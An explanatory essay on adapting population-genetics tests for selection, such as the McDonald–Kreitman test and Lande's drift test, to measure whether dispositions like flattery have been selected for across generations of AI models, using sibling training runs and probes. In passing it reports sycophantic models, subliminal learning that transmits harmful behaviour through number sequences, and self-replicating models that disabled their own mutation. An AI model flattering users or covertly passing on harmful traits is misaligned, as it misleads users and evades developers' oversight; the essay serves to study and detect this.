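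An AI developer could do something similar by logging every training run, including the abandoned ones, and recording which runs changed the behaviour in question. The log would need constant updating because the chance that a change affects behaviour can shift over time. Hu's formulas, for example, accumulated inert parts as they evolved, so later changes were less likely to affect the results. The log would also need to cover many runs, and few developers can afford to train a large model hundreds of times.

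### Where experimenters could identify neutral changes

The closest thing in AI to a synonymous site comes from *Self-Replicating Language Models*. The paper's simplest model reproduces through a program of 1,791 characters. Running the program trains a new model to write out the same program, and any errors in the new copy are mutations. Over three generations of 20 offspring each, 43 of the 60 copies were exact. The other 17 had errors, all of them lethal. One error garbled the name of the file where the new model had to be saved.

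A second version of the program had another 1,027 characters of comments, which the computer ignores but the model still has to copy. One of its offspring survived with "evs." in place of "ever" in a comment. All 20 of that model's offspring inherited the error, and one of them passed it to all 20 of its own. Comments meet the main requirements for a neutral reference because a tester can count their characters, the same copying process produces errors in comments and in code, and an error in a comment normally does no harm.

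Whether a change was neutral depended on the criterion for success. In one lineage, fitness depended on both the accuracy and the cost of copying, and the program carried a 2,141-character short story as a comment. Over 300 steps the story gradually lost its meaning, and two deletions cut it to 1,282 characters, which reduced the cost of every later copy. In another lineage, fitness depended only on the score in a block-catching game, so a mutation that doubled the cost of copying persisted because cost didn't affect which offspring survived.

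*Self-Replicating Language Models* also reports a version in which random mutations changed individual weights. At the highest mutation rate, about one of a network's 10,761 weights changed per offspring, so the changes were discrete and countable. But most of the mutations that had any visible effect damaged the code for copying. At the highest rate, most populations died out, and twelve survived by disabling mutation. Developers do not make new models this way, so the experiment cannot be applied directly as a reference for commercial lineages.

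Ordinary software tolerates random changes better. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) copied, deleted or swapped random pieces of code in 22 programs, and 36.8% of the altered programs still passed all their tests. Weak tests explain only part of this. For simple sorting programs, whose tests covered every instruction, an average of 26.7% still passed. The researchers examined 35 neutral variants of one sorting program by hand, and all of them sorted correctly. The most common difference was in the spacing of the output.

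What counted as neutral nevertheless depended on the tests. When the only requirement was that a sorting program run without crashing, 84.8% of the changes passed. In another experiment, Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 variants of each program that passed the existing tests. In eight of the programs, at least one variant also fixed a planted bug that those tests had missed. Under tests that detected the bug, the same change would have been advantageous. Similarly, a change to an AI model may leave every benchmark score the same but alter a disposition that no benchmark measures and that affects whether users keep the model.

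*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) collects 935 ablations of AI systems from 161 publications. In an ablation, researchers remove or alter one component of a system and measure the effect on its performance. Of the 568 major ablations, which removed a whole component, 68% were harmful, 19% neutral and 13% beneficial. Among 213 minor ablations, such as changes to a setting, 32% were neutral.

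These percentages are not mutation rates, because researchers choose which components to remove, often to show that a component they added is useful. They also start from a finished design, whose less useful parts they may already have discarded. Spiro calls the experimenter a "sighted mutagen" to explain why beneficial changes were more common than in the organisms used for comparison, where they made up 1–6%. The share of beneficial changes also varied with how Spiro collected the ablations. None of the 140 from a manual search of landmark papers were beneficial, compared with 15.3% of the 795 that a language model extracted from a wider set.

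The 19% therefore shows that some components make no measurable difference to performance, but it does not give the rate at which neutral changes arise in a lineage. It also does not show that removing those components is neutral for other traits. Removing a component could leave a benchmark score unchanged but make the model more likely to take risks.

### Wording habits and trivial preferences

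With commercial models, a tester can use probes as sites. A probe is a fixed question or scenario given to every model, and a change occurs when parent and child answer differently. The neutral reference would be a set of probes whose answers don't affect which models people keep.

Arbitrary wording habits, such as preferring "but" to "however" or using dashes instead of commas, are easy to count in this way. But they don't change independently. If a developer adds training examples in a new house style, hundreds of habits may change at once. A tester who treated 200 such changes as separate events would greatly overestimate the precision of the reference.

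Wording is also unlikely to be neutral, because people who compare two answers see the style as well as the content and may choose the one that reads better. Some wording habits are also part of the disposition being tested. For example, a model that starts praising every question has become more flattering as well as changing its wording.

Trivial preferences are more promising, such as whether a model picks heads or tails, or which of two names it gives a shopkeeper in a story. No ordinary evaluation rewards either choice, and a tester can write hundreds of these probes. A model's answers to them may be less stable than its answers about flattery, so the tester also has to measure how often each kind of answer changes without selection.

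The ratio of functional to neutral change should be compared with the ratio expected without selection, which may not be 1. Suppose a tester has 400 probes for flattery and 400 for trivial preferences, and the answers to 60 flattery probes and 80 trivial ones change between two releases, a ratio of 0.75. If an average of 30 flattery answers and 80 trivial answers change in successors that nobody selected, the ratio expected from chance alone is 0.375, so flattery has changed twice as fast as expected. Comparing 0.75 with 1 would wrongly suggest that selection had slowed change in flattery answers.

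This correction works only if the unselected successors were trained on the same data as the new release. If the release's new training data contained more flattery, the ratio could double even though nobody preferred a flattering model. Genes are less prone to this problem because synonymous and nonsynonymous sites lie side by side and are subject to much the same copying errors. In contrast, training data can easily change how much a model flatters without affecting its choice between heads and tails.

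A trivial preference will spread along with whatever trait developers select for, but it can still serve as a neutral reference unless it is connected to that trait. Suppose a developer keeps the best programmer out of ten candidate models, three of which prefer tails to heads. If the preference is unrelated to programming skill, the chance that the chosen model prefers tails is 30%, the same as if the developer had picked at random. Similarly, selection at one site in a genome does not change the average long-run rate of neutral change at neighbouring sites.

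### When a trivial preference carries a disposition

Subliminal learning shows that such connections can be unexpected. In one example, a student model picks up its teacher's preference for cats from number sequences. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2025, found that number sequences could also pass on harmful behaviour, even after they removed numbers with obvious negative associations. The transfer usually failed when the teacher and student came from different base models.

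Cloud and colleagues also explained this mathematically. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and the teacher then takes a small training step towards some goal. If the student takes a small enough step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any subject, it cannot move away from that goal and will usually move closer to it. This is because the outputs depend on the same weights as the trait. In one demonstration, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits by imitating a teacher's responses to random noise, using only outputs that did not stand for any digit.

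A tester might use a favourite animal or a choice of numbers as a neutral reference. Suppose developers favour flattering models and train each new release on text from the previous one. The text may transmit trivial preferences along with the flattery, so the trivial answers change more often than they would by chance. This inflates the ratio's denominator, and strong selection for flattery could then produce a ratio near 1.

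It is unclear how often this would happen, because researchers still disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on one particular fine-tuning method. The risk is probably greatest among models that share a base model, as they do in many of the lineages a tester would want to study. Trivial preferences that differ between unrelated families may be safer, but those families also differ in their data and training recipes.

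A tester could look for these connections in sibling runs. If the more flattering siblings also tend to prefer tails, that preference is a poor reference for flattery. But with ten siblings, the tester would find only strong connections, because a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the tester checked 400 unrelated preferences, about 20 would pass that threshold by chance. Discarding every preference above the threshold would therefore remove some good reference probes and keep many with a weaker connection to flattery.

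## How would a McDonald–Kreitman test of model generations work?

To interpret a ratio of functional to neutral changes, a tester needs to know what ratio chance alone would produce. In *Adaptive Protein Evolution at the Adh Locus in Drosophila* (1991), the geneticists John McDonald and Martin Kreitman found a way to estimate this from the species under study. They counted genetic differences both within a species and between species. The variation within a species shows which mutations are harmless enough to persist. If only chance is at work, the differences between species should have the same ratio of functional to neutral changes as the variation within a species. Sibling runs could provide the corresponding variation within a generation of AI models.

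### Why the two ratios should match

The test needs four counts from a gene. Polymorphisms here are sites that vary within a species. A fixed difference is a site where all sampled members of one species have the same letter and all sampled members of the other have a different one.

| | Fixed differences | Polymorphisms |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsynonymous | Dn | Pn |
| Synonymous | Ds | Ps |

Suppose that synonymous mutations are neutral and arise at rate u per generation in each copy of the gene. Nonsynonymous mutations arise at rate v. A fraction f of these are neutral, and the rest are so harmful that they vanish almost at once.

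A population with N copies of the gene produces Nu synonymous mutations per generation, and each has a 1/N chance of fixation. They therefore become fixed at the rate u, whatever the size of the population. If two species have accumulated differences for T generations, Ds is about uT and Dn is about fvT. The number of polymorphisms depends on the population's size and history and on how many individuals the geneticist samples, but these affect both kinds of neutral mutation equally. If C stands for their combined effect, Ps is uC and Pn is fvC. Then

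Dn/Ds = fv/u = Pn/Ps.

T and C cancel, so the tester doesn't need to know the age of the species, the size of the population or the share of mutations that are harmful. *The McDonald-Kreitman Test and its Extensions under Frequent Adaptation* (Messer and Petrov, 2012) adds that differences in mutation rate across the genome matter little, because the two kinds of site are close together.

Beneficial mutations make the two ratios unequal because they spread quickly. In a population with 10,000 copies of a gene, a neutral mutation that reaches fixation takes about 20,000 generations on average, while one with a 1% advantage takes fewer than 2,000. A geneticist who samples the population at one moment will rarely find a beneficial mutation that is still spreading, so these mutations add to Dn but hardly at all to Pn.

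Chance alone predicts Ds × Pn/Ps nonsynonymous fixed differences. The share of the observed ones that positive selection accounts for, which geneticists call alpha (α), is therefore

α = 1 − (Ds × Pn)/(Dn × Ps).

### The alcohol gene in fruit flies

McDonald and Kreitman tried the test on the gene for alcohol dehydrogenase (Adh), an enzyme that breaks down alcohol, in three species of fruit fly. They had 30 DNA sequences, according to *Inferring the distribution of selective effects from a time inhomogeneous model*. *Detecting positive selection in the genome* (Booker, Jackson and Keightley, 2017) gives the counts.

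| | Fixed differences | Polymorphisms |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsynonymous | 7 | 2 |
| Synonymous | 17 | 42 |

Within species, there was one nonsynonymous polymorphism for every 21 synonymous ones. At that ratio, 17 synonymous fixed differences should come with about 0.8 nonsynonymous ones, but there were seven. So

α = 1 − (17 × 2)/(7 × 42) = 0.88,

which attributes about six of the seven to positive selection. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a table at least this uneven if the two true ratios are equal. Here it is about 0.7%.

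The dN/dS ratio would not have revealed this positive selection. A typical gene has about three times as many nonsynonymous sites as synonymous ones, so the ratio for these fixed differences is roughly 0.14, which normally indicates negative selection. Negative selection was removing most changes to the protein. The McDonald–Kreitman test can detect positive selection alongside it, because the low number of nonsynonymous polymorphisms already reflects the removal of harmful changes.

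However, the estimate depends heavily on the count of nonsynonymous polymorphisms, which was two. If there had been five, α would have fallen only to 0.71, but the probability from Fisher's test would have risen to about 9%.

*Pervasive Natural Selection in the Drosophila Genome?* (Sella, Petrov and colleagues, 2009) explains that the estimates that selection caused around half of the protein changes in fruit flies come from extending this test to many more genes. Estimates vary widely between organisms, and *asymptoticMK* (Haller and Messer, 2017) cites values close to zero for yeast and many plants.

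### A table for two generations of models

Hedge and Wilson note that microbiologists apply the McDonald–Kreitman test to sub-populations as well as species, for example to compare changes within one host with changes between hosts. A tester could therefore use it to compare two generations of a model family.

The tester would train several siblings in each generation and give them all the same probes. Some probes would measure a disposition, such as flattery, and others would serve as the neutral reference, such as trivial preferences. A probe counts as fixed if every model in the older generation gives one answer and every model in the newer generation gives another. It counts as variable if siblings of the same generation disagree. The tester leaves out of the table any probe that every model answers the same way. Because a language model's answers can vary between attempts, the tester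 should ask each question many times and record the model's most common answer.

A hypothetical result might look like this.

| | Fixed | Variable |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition probes | 30 | 20 |
| Neutral probes | 40 | 80 |

Among the neutral probes, there is one fixed difference for every two variable probes. If chance alone governed the disposition as well, its 20 variable probes would come with 10 fixed differences. There are 30, so

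α = 1 − (40 × 20)/(30 × 80) = 0.67.

Two-thirds of the fixed changes in flattery are in excess of what chance predicts. According to Fisher's exact test, chance would produce a table this uneven about 0.2% of the time. The tester can use different numbers of neutral and disposition probes, because each row uses the same probes for both columns and their number cancels out.

The tester needs enough siblings in each generation to tell fixed probes from variable ones. With only three, many variable probes would look fixed. If a training recipe produces a certain answer in 80% of runs, three siblings will all give that answer about half the time, while ten siblings will do so about 11% of the time.

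As of December 2026, no McDonald–Kreitman test of AI models appears to have been published. The closest work uses other parts of population genetics. Riis illustrates the theory of drift and selection in text with a simple word-prediction model fitted to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. Gilestro followed three lineages of small language models through six generations, with three training seeds for each set-up. Repeated runs like these could fill the column for variable probes, but Gilestro compared average accuracy on six skills and did not count the answers that had become fixed.

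### Fixed differences have to start as variation

In fruit flies, every fixed difference was once a polymorphism. The test relies on this, because otherwise there would be no reason to expect polymorphisms to predict fixed differences.

A lineage of fine-tuned models can work in the same way. Suppose a developer fine-tunes ten siblings from one parent, and on each of 80 neutral probes and 20 disposition probes, three of the ten answer differently from the parent. If the developer picks one sibling at random as the base for the next generation, it will have, on average, 24 new neutral answers and 6 new disposition answers. If all its descendants inherit these answers, they become fixed differences from the original parent, in the same four-to-one ratio as the variable probes. If the developer instead picks the most flattering sibling, it might have 24 new neutral answers and 15 new disposition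 answers, which gives an α of 0.6.

Retraining from scratch breaks this connection, because most accidental answers disappear with the old weights. Fixed differences then come from changes to the data or the recipe, which the tester cannot predict from variation between seeds. The test could still work if the developer chose among several candidate recipes and the tester trained siblings from each. The differences between recipes would then be the variation that the developer selected from.

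Even when models inherit their weights, Fisher's test can give a probability that is far too low, because it treats each probe as a separate event. The 15 flattering answers in the example all came from one choice. A developer who picks at random among ten siblings has a one in ten chance of picking the most flattering, however many probes the tester uses, so one choice can't provide stronger evidence than that. Two successive choices of the most flattering sibling would happen by luck exactly 1% of the time, so a tester needs at least three choices among ten siblings to get a probability below 1%.

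Geneticists face a milder version of this problem, because recombination eventually separates most mutations. *The Dynamics of Genetic Draft in Rapidly Adapting Populations* (2013) notes that the standard test assumes beneficial mutations are rare and spread independently, and that neither assumption holds when a population adapts quickly. Neutral changes can also accumulate unevenly. Bastolla, Porto and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical properties of neutral evolution*, simulated proteins that could accept any mutation that left their folded shape stable. The share of acceptable mutations rose and fell as the sequence changed, so the number of neutral changes varied much more than the usual statistics allow.

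### New training data can produce the same table

A new mutation in a fruit fly starts in a single animal and can reach the whole species only by spreading, but training data can give every sibling model the same new answer at once. Biased variation then looks exactly like selection, which is the most serious difficulty in applying the test to AI models.

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical table always chose among siblings at random, and chance fixed 10 of the 30 disposition answers. The other 20 changed in every sibling because the developer switched to a data mix with more flattering text between the two generations. The table's four numbers and its α of 0.67 would be the same, even though nobody preferred one model to another. An answer that goes from absent to universal in one step never appears among the variable probes. The test attributes such answers to selection, on the assumption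 that they spread too fast for the sample to catch.

In a model family, α measures the share of fixed differences that variation between siblings doesn't explain. The control is again a set of unselected successors, this time trained from the old parent on the new data. The tester counts the answers that change in all of them. If 20 disposition answers change, the new data explains the whole excess. If only 5 change, 15 of the 30 fixed differences still need an explanation. The neutral probes need the same check, because new data may change some of those answers too.

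The control removes any effect of the data, including the effect of choosing it. If a developer adopted the new mix because earlier models trained on it were popular, there was selection among data mixes, but a tester using the control would classify its effect as biased variation. To detect this selection, the tester would have to treat the competing data mixes as the population and compare those the developer kept with those it dropped.

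### Variants that linger before they disappear

The derivation relies on harmful mutations disappearing almost at once, but mildly harmful ones can last for many generations. They add to Pn while they last but rarely become fixed, so the test overestimates the number of fixed differences due to chance and underestimates α.

Messer and Petrov measured this error by simulating a population of 10,000 individuals for a million generations. In one simulation, selection caused 40% of the functional fixed differences, but the test estimated this share as −0.2, which is impossible. They had already applied the usual remedy of leaving out rare variants, in this case those with a frequency below 10%. Leaving out all variants below 50% raised the estimate only to 0.18. Some mildly harmful mutations exceed the cutoff because they lie close to a beneficial mutation and become common along with it. After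 recombination separates the two, the harmful mutation may take a long time to decline.

A cutoff also wastes data. Murga-Moreno, Coronado-Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *impMKT*, calculate that a 15% cutoff discards up to 80% of the polymorphisms in an average fruit fly gene and up to 90% in a human one. They propose removing only the estimated number of harmful polymorphisms. Their example has 11 nonsynonymous and 17 synonymous polymorphisms, and 15 nonsynonymous and 8 synonymous fixed differences. Above the cutoff are 4 nonsynonymous and 11 synonymous polymorphisms. At that ratio, the 6 synonymous polymorphisms below the cutoff should come with about 2 nonsynonymous ones, but there are 7, so they remove 5. This lowers the probability from Fisher's test from 9.3% to 1.7%, while applying the full cutoff lowers it to 4.5%. The 1.7% is somewhat optimistic because the calculation treats the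 estimate of 5 as exact.

Messer and Petrov's own solution, the asymptotic McDonald–Kreitman test, calculates α separately for variants at each frequency x:

α(x) = 1 − (Ds/Dn) × Pn(x)/Ps(x).

The more common a variant is, the less likely it is to be harmful, so α(x) should approach the true value as x rises. Messer and Petrov fit a curve of the form a + b·e^(−cx) to these values of α(x) and read off its value at x = 1. Distortions that affect the frequencies of both kinds of mutation equally cancel out. For human genes, the method gave an α of 0.13, while the standard test with a 10% cutoff gave −0.05. For fruit flies, the method gave 0.57.

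Haller and Messer later tested the method on simulated populations, with 20 runs for each set of conditions. The table shows averages for some of those conditions.

| Simulation | True α | Asymptotic estimate | Original estimate | Asymptotic error | Original error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| One-fifth as many beneficial mutations | 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.10 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
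| Genome one-tenth as long | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| One-tenth as many generations | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The correction works well with plenty of data but loses much of its advantage over the original test when there are few mutations. In the shortest simulations, it was no more accurate.

AI developers would also produce variants that appear among sibling models but rarely get passed on. For example, some training runs might produce rude models that the developer would almost never choose. If rudeness made 30 more disposition probes variable in the hypothetical table, α would fall from 0.67 to 0.17, even if selection for flattery were just as strong.

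Corrections based on frequency would not solve this for sibling runs. In a fly population, a mutation at 90% frequency has usually spread over many generations, so it has already survived a long period of selection. An answer that nine out of ten siblings give is common because training tends to produce it, so its frequency is no evidence of whether developers would keep it. The asymptotic correction, the cutoffs and the method of Murga-Moreno and colleagues all depend on the link between frequency and survival. They would make more sense for a large family of fine-tunes that people have copied and modified over many generations, such as those on Hugging Face.

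For sibling runs, a developer's own release checks could serve the same purpose. The tester would count variation only among siblings that pass the checks, which would exclude variants the developer would have rejected anyway. This would not exclude dispositions that people find slightly off-putting but that don't cause a model to fail a check.

### When standards change between generations

The test uses today's variation to estimate what chance would have fixed in the past. This works only if negative selection has stayed equally strict, and a change in population size can make it more or less strict. In a small population, chance can carry mildly harmful mutations to fixation. If the population then grows, selection becomes more effective and removes similar mutations before they become common. The old fixed differences remain but the matching polymorphisms are gone, which looks like positive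 selection. *Similar rates of protein adaptation in Drosophila miranda and D. melanogaster* warns that even fairly modest growth can have this effect. A shrinking population can hide real adaptation, as *Factors That Affect the Rates of Adaptive and Nonadaptive Evolution* explains for humans.

Booker and colleagues, for example, estimated α for the protein differences between house mice and brown rats. They got 0.32 using polymorphisms from mice and −0.29 using polymorphisms from rats. They attribute the negative value to a past collapse in the rat population, which let mildly harmful mutations become more common.

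The number of candidate models a developer chooses among can change just as much, and so can the checks that candidates must pass. Suppose that a developer once had no test for flattery. Forty flattery probes varied among the candidates, and chance fixed 20 flattering answers over several generations, at the same rate as for the neutral probes. The developer then introduces a flattery test, and only 10 probes still vary among the candidates that pass it. With the neutral counts of 40 and 80 from before, α is

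1 − (40 × 10)/(20 × 80) = 0.75.

The result suggests strong selection for flattery, although the developer's only preference was against it.

Chen, Yang and colleagues argue in *Two decades of suspect evidence for adaptive molecular evolution* (2021) that errors like this are common in biology. They ran the McDonald–Kreitman test on 5,425 fruit fly genes, along with a method that looks for positive selection by comparing several species. The McDonald–Kreitman test identified 186 genes and the other method 145, but only nine genes were on both lists, when about five would be expected by chance. To check whether the tests lacked data, they merged neighbouring genes into 200 groups. The tests then identified 112 and 36 groups, with 20 in common, the number expected by chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that negative selection rarely stays constant for long and that researchers often mistake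 its changes for positive selection. Sella and colleagues had earlier viewed the fruit fly results more favourably, considering it very unlikely that bias explained all of them, because α was high in species with different population histories.

Preferences can also fluctuate. Gossmann, Waxman and Eyre-Walker (2014), in *Fluctuating Selection Models and Mcdonald-Kreitman Type Analyses*, show that a mutation whose advantage varies around an average of zero can produce evidence of adaptation. That evidence is partly genuine, because most of the mutations that spread happened to be beneficial while they existed. A disposition that users liked for a year and then tired of could leave the same evidence. A positive result would mean that selection favoured the disposition at some point, but it might no longer do so.

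Geneticists have tried to correct for population history by estimating it from the polymorphisms, but this can produce a good estimate of α while getting the history wrong. Messer and Petrov tested one program that makes this correction, DFE-alpha, on simulated populations of constant size. Its estimates of α were nearly right only when they allowed for a change in population size, and the program then always inferred a large expansion that had never happened. The false expansion compensated for the effects of beneficial mutations on neighbouring DNA.

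AI testers may not need to infer the past. If a developer has kept the old weights and recipes, the tester can train siblings for each generation and apply the checks used at the time. In the flattery example, this would recover the 40 probes that used to vary and give an α of zero.

### Small counts and pooled topics

Many single genes have too little variation for the test. *Immune genes undergo more adaptive evolution than non-immune system genes* covers 54 water flea genes, but only 40 varied enough to test. Three gave significant or nearly significant results, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. A tester with only a few probes on each topic would have the same problem. Sella and colleagues single out the number of synonymous polymorphisms. This number is usually small and appears in the denominator of the formula for α, so a difference of one or two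 can change α considerably.

Adding up the counts from many genes reduces this noise, but Sella and colleagues warn that it can create a bias. Adding up counts from probes on different topics can do the same. In this hypothetical example, everything in both topics is due to chance.

| | Disposition, fixed | Disposition, variable | Neutral, fixed | Neutral, variable | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
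| Medicine | 5 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Politics | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 45 | 40 | 40 | 90 | 0.60 |

Based on the totals, selection appears to have fixed 60% of the differences in the disposition. The totals give this result because most of the variable neutral probes come from medicine, while most of the fixed disposition probes come from politics, so politics is being compared with a standard taken mainly from medicine.

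The tester can avoid this by calculating how many fixed differences to expect by chance in each topic and then adding these predictions. Here they are 5 and 40, which add up to the 45 observed. This correction is easy to apply to AI models, because the tester only has to divide the probes into topics beforehand. Very small counts remain a problem, because the tester can't calculate a prediction for a topic with no variable neutral probes.

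### One release per generation leaves no variation to count

Companies normally release only one version of a model at a time, and outsiders cannot train its siblings. With only one model in each generation, there are no siblings whose answers could differ, so both counts in the column for variable probes are zero and the formula for α divides zero by zero.

Biologists sometimes have the same gap in their data. For *Comparative Population Genetics of the Immunity Gene, Relish*, researchers sampled five to eight lines of most of their fruit fly species but only one of *Drosophila miranda*, so their table gives "n/a" for variation within that species.

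The test requires an estimate of how often another training run with the same recipe would produce a model that usually gives a different answer. Asking one model the same question many times doesn't provide this, because it only measures how consistent that model is.

The column for fixed differences becomes unreliable too, because with one model per generation, every changed answer looks fixed, including those on which siblings would have disagreed. Suppose half of the variable probes in the first hypothetical table happened to differ between the two released models. The tester would count 80 changed neutral answers instead of 40, and 40 changed disposition answers instead of 30. The ratio of disposition changes to neutral changes would fall from 0.75 to 0.5, and the tester could not tell how many of the changes were accidents of a single run.

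An outsider could borrow an estimate of variation from an open model family whose developers published several sibling runs, but this would be risky. In the mouse and rat results, the choice between two related species was enough to change the sign of α. A company's training recipe, data and release checks may differ from an open family's by much more than those two species differ from each other.

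## Can dispositions measured on a scale be tested against chance?

The McDonald–Kreitman test counts answers that switch from one kind to another, but dispositions such as flattery vary by degree. Biologists have the same problem with body size or tooth length, which have no separate sites to count, so they test whether the trait has changed more than expected by chance. To do this for a model family, a tester needs a score for each release and an estimate of how much the score varies between sibling runs.

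### Why a score can be better than a count

Suppose one model flatters the user in 55% of its attempts at a probe, and its successor does so in 95%. Flattery is the most common answer for both, so counting the probes where the most common answer changed would miss the difference. The average share of flattering answers across 400 probes would include it, along with many smaller shifts that also leave the most common answer unchanged.

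A score also gives one observation per model, so the tester doesn't count answers that changed together as separate events.

A score is useful only if models have stable tendencies to measure. *Machine individuality* (2026) analyses 74.9 million ratings that ten open-weight models gave to over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as the age at which people learn a word. Stable peculiarities of individual models accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% to 34.0% across the scales. But instructions can matter more than the model. In *EigenBench* (2025), researchers gave five leading models five personas and scored the 25 combinations on their values. The persona explained 79% of the variance and the model 21%. A tester should therefore give every generation the same instructions.

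Asking models to describe themselves is a poor substitute for observing their behaviour. Across all the models in *The Personality Illusion* (2025), none of six self-reported traits significantly predicted how much risk a model took in a behavioural task.

### How far chance can carry a score

Let x₀ be the score of a lineage's first model. Each generation adds a random change e, which is zero on average and has variance V_m, the mutational variance. After t generations the score is

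x_t = x₀ + e₁ + e₂ + … + e_t.

The variances of independent changes add up, so the total shift has variance V_m × t. If two lineages separated t generations ago, both have been accumulating changes, and the difference between them has variance 2V_m × t. (Genetics textbooks often include another factor of two, because they define mutational variance differently for organisms with two copies of each gene.)

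Suppose sibling runs have a standard deviation of 2 points on a flattery scale, so V_m is 4. After five generations the variance is 20, and the standard deviation is about 4.5 points. A shift of 12 points is 2.7 standard deviations from zero. If the changes follow a bell curve, a shift at least that large has a probability of 0.7%. The same shift would be more likely in a longer lineage.

| Generations | Standard deviation of the shift | Probability of a shift of 12 points or more, in either direction |
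|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | under 0.001% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 6.3 | 6% |
| 20 | 8.9 | 18% |

A 12-point gap between two lineages that split five generations ago also has a probability of 6%, because ten generations of change separate them, five in each lineage.

These probabilities treat V_m as known. *The Neutral Divergence of Quantitative Traits* (2015), a draft textbook chapter, calculates that the true value of a variance estimated from ten observations could plausibly be anywhere from about half the estimate to more than three times it. Allowing for this uncertainty raises the probability of the 12-point shift from 0.7% to about 2.5%. Measurement error needs separate treatment because it makes siblings look more different than they are but doesn't accumulate over generations. A tester who multiplies it by t will overestimate how much change chance would produce.

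The formula also assumes that each model inherits its parent's chance deviations, so it does not fit a lineage that developers retrain from scratch. The closest genetic counterpart is the "house-of-cards" model, in which each mutation replaces the old effect instead of adding to it, so differences between populations stop growing. If every release starts from new weights and the recipe stays the same, the chance difference between any two releases has variance 2V_m, however many generations separate them. In the example, that is a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a 12-point shift would be more than four standard deviations.

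The changes also don't have to follow a bell curve. In the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues, some runs produced models that followed almost every wrong suggestion, while others with the same settings did not. Suppose that one run in 20 produces a change of nine points, up or down with equal probability, and the rest produce no change. The standard deviation is again about 2 points. Under a bell curve, the probability of a shift of nine points or more over five generations would be about 5%, but the true probability is 22%.

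A tester can avoid this error by simulating lineages from the differences observed between siblings. The closest biological precedent is *Compensatory trans‐regulatory alleles minimizing variation in TDH3 expression*, a study of how strongly yeast cells switch on one gene. The study built a neutral model for that trait from the measured effects of new mutations, using about 1,500 mutants that earlier researchers had collected without regard to the gene's activity.

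### Lande's test for fossils

The first test of this kind comes from Lande (1976), in *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution*, which asks whether drift could explain changes in the teeth of fossil mammals. Fossils don't reveal mutational variance, so Lande began with the variance σ² among animals living at the same time and the share of it that they inherit, h². If N randomly chosen parents produce each generation, the population's average moves by chance with variance h²σ²/N per generation. For an observed shift z over t generations, the critical population size is

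N* = 1.96² × h²t/(z/σ)².

In a population larger than N*, drift would produce so large a shift less than 5% of the time.

According to *The Neutral Divergence of Quantitative Traits*, drift could have produced the amount of change seen in early horses' teeth over 42 million years if h² was near 0.5 and the population was smaller than about 60,000, which is plausible. Lande also warned that drift will sometimes look like a trend.

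In 1988 Michael Turelli and colleagues proposed a version that uses mutational variance instead and assumes that mutation and drift have reached a balance. The two versions can give different results. *The Neutral Divergence of Quantitative Traits* applies both to a fossil foraminifer, a single-celled sea creature, whose size changed by 1.49 standard deviations over about 500,000 generations. Lande's version rules out drift unless the population was below about 260,000, and fossil evidence suggests it was above a million. Under the mutational version, drift could have produced the change even if mutational variance were thousands of times smaller than is typical of living species.

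The choice is easier for AI models because both versions give the same answer when a developer picks one of several siblings at random and builds the next generation on its weights. In that case N is 1 and the child inherits everything (h² = 1), so Lande's h²σ²/N equals the variance between siblings.

Lande also advised rescaling a trait if its variability depends on its average. This applies to any score with a maximum. A model that flatters users 95% of the time has little room to rise, so its siblings will differ less than those of a model at 50%. Replacing percentages with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of flattering to other answers, reduces this problem. On that scale, a rise from 85% to 97% is more than three times as large as one from 50% to 62%.

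### What too little change would mean

A score can also move less than chance predicts. The usual explanation is stabilising selection, which removes variants on both sides of a favoured value. Developers would cause it if they rejected any candidate that felt different from the current release, even if they never measured what had changed.

One lineage can hardly ever show this, because chance most often produces small shifts. In the five-generation example, the shift would have to be under about 0.13 points to fall among the smallest 2.5% of outcomes. The spread across several lineages is more informative. If ten lineages separate from one parent, chance predicts a variance of 20 between their scores after five generations, and 95% of the time the observed variance will lie between 6 and 42. That range is so wide that a lot of selection could go undetected. *The Neutral Divergence of Quantitative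 Traits* calculates that if the true variance is half what drift predicts, a test on ten lineages will fail to detect the difference 80% of the time. Estimating the variance to within about 10% takes some 200 lineages.

More generations also help, because under steady stabilising selection the variance between lineages stops growing and levels off near V_m/(2a), where a is the share of any deviation that selection removes per generation. If a is 10%, the standard deviation between lineages is 3.6 points after five generations, compared with 4.5 under drift. After 50 generations it is about 4.5, compared with 14 under drift. A plateau alone does not prove selection, because the variance also levels off if lineages retrain from scratch or keep receiving the same real data.

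Biologists often find less change than drift alone would produce. *The Neutral Divergence of Quantitative Traits* reports that mammal skulls have evolved between ten and a hundred times more slowly than the slowest rate drift predicts. The chapter attributes this to stabilising selection but says the test can exaggerate the gap. The predicted rate depends on laboratory estimates of mutational variance, which can be too high because they come from tiny populations, where harmful mutations survive that would disappear in the wild.

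### A neutral trait that other traits hold back

Fruit fly wings show how a trait can change slowly even without selection on the trait itself. Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Fly wing evolution explained by a neutral model with mutational pleiotropy*, reanalysed the positions of vein intersections on more than 50,000 wings from over 100 species. Over 40 million years these positions had changed far less than their mutational variance predicts. Under a rate test, such slow change would normally indicate selection on the wings.

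Jiang and Zhang proposed that the vein positions might be neutral, but most mutations that move them also damage other traits. Geneticists call such multiple effects pleiotropy. In their simulation, 20 neutral traits each shared mutations with other traits under stabilising selection, and selection removed any mutation that harmed those other traits too much. Most of the neutral traits diverged about 10,000 times less than expected from the total supply of mutations.

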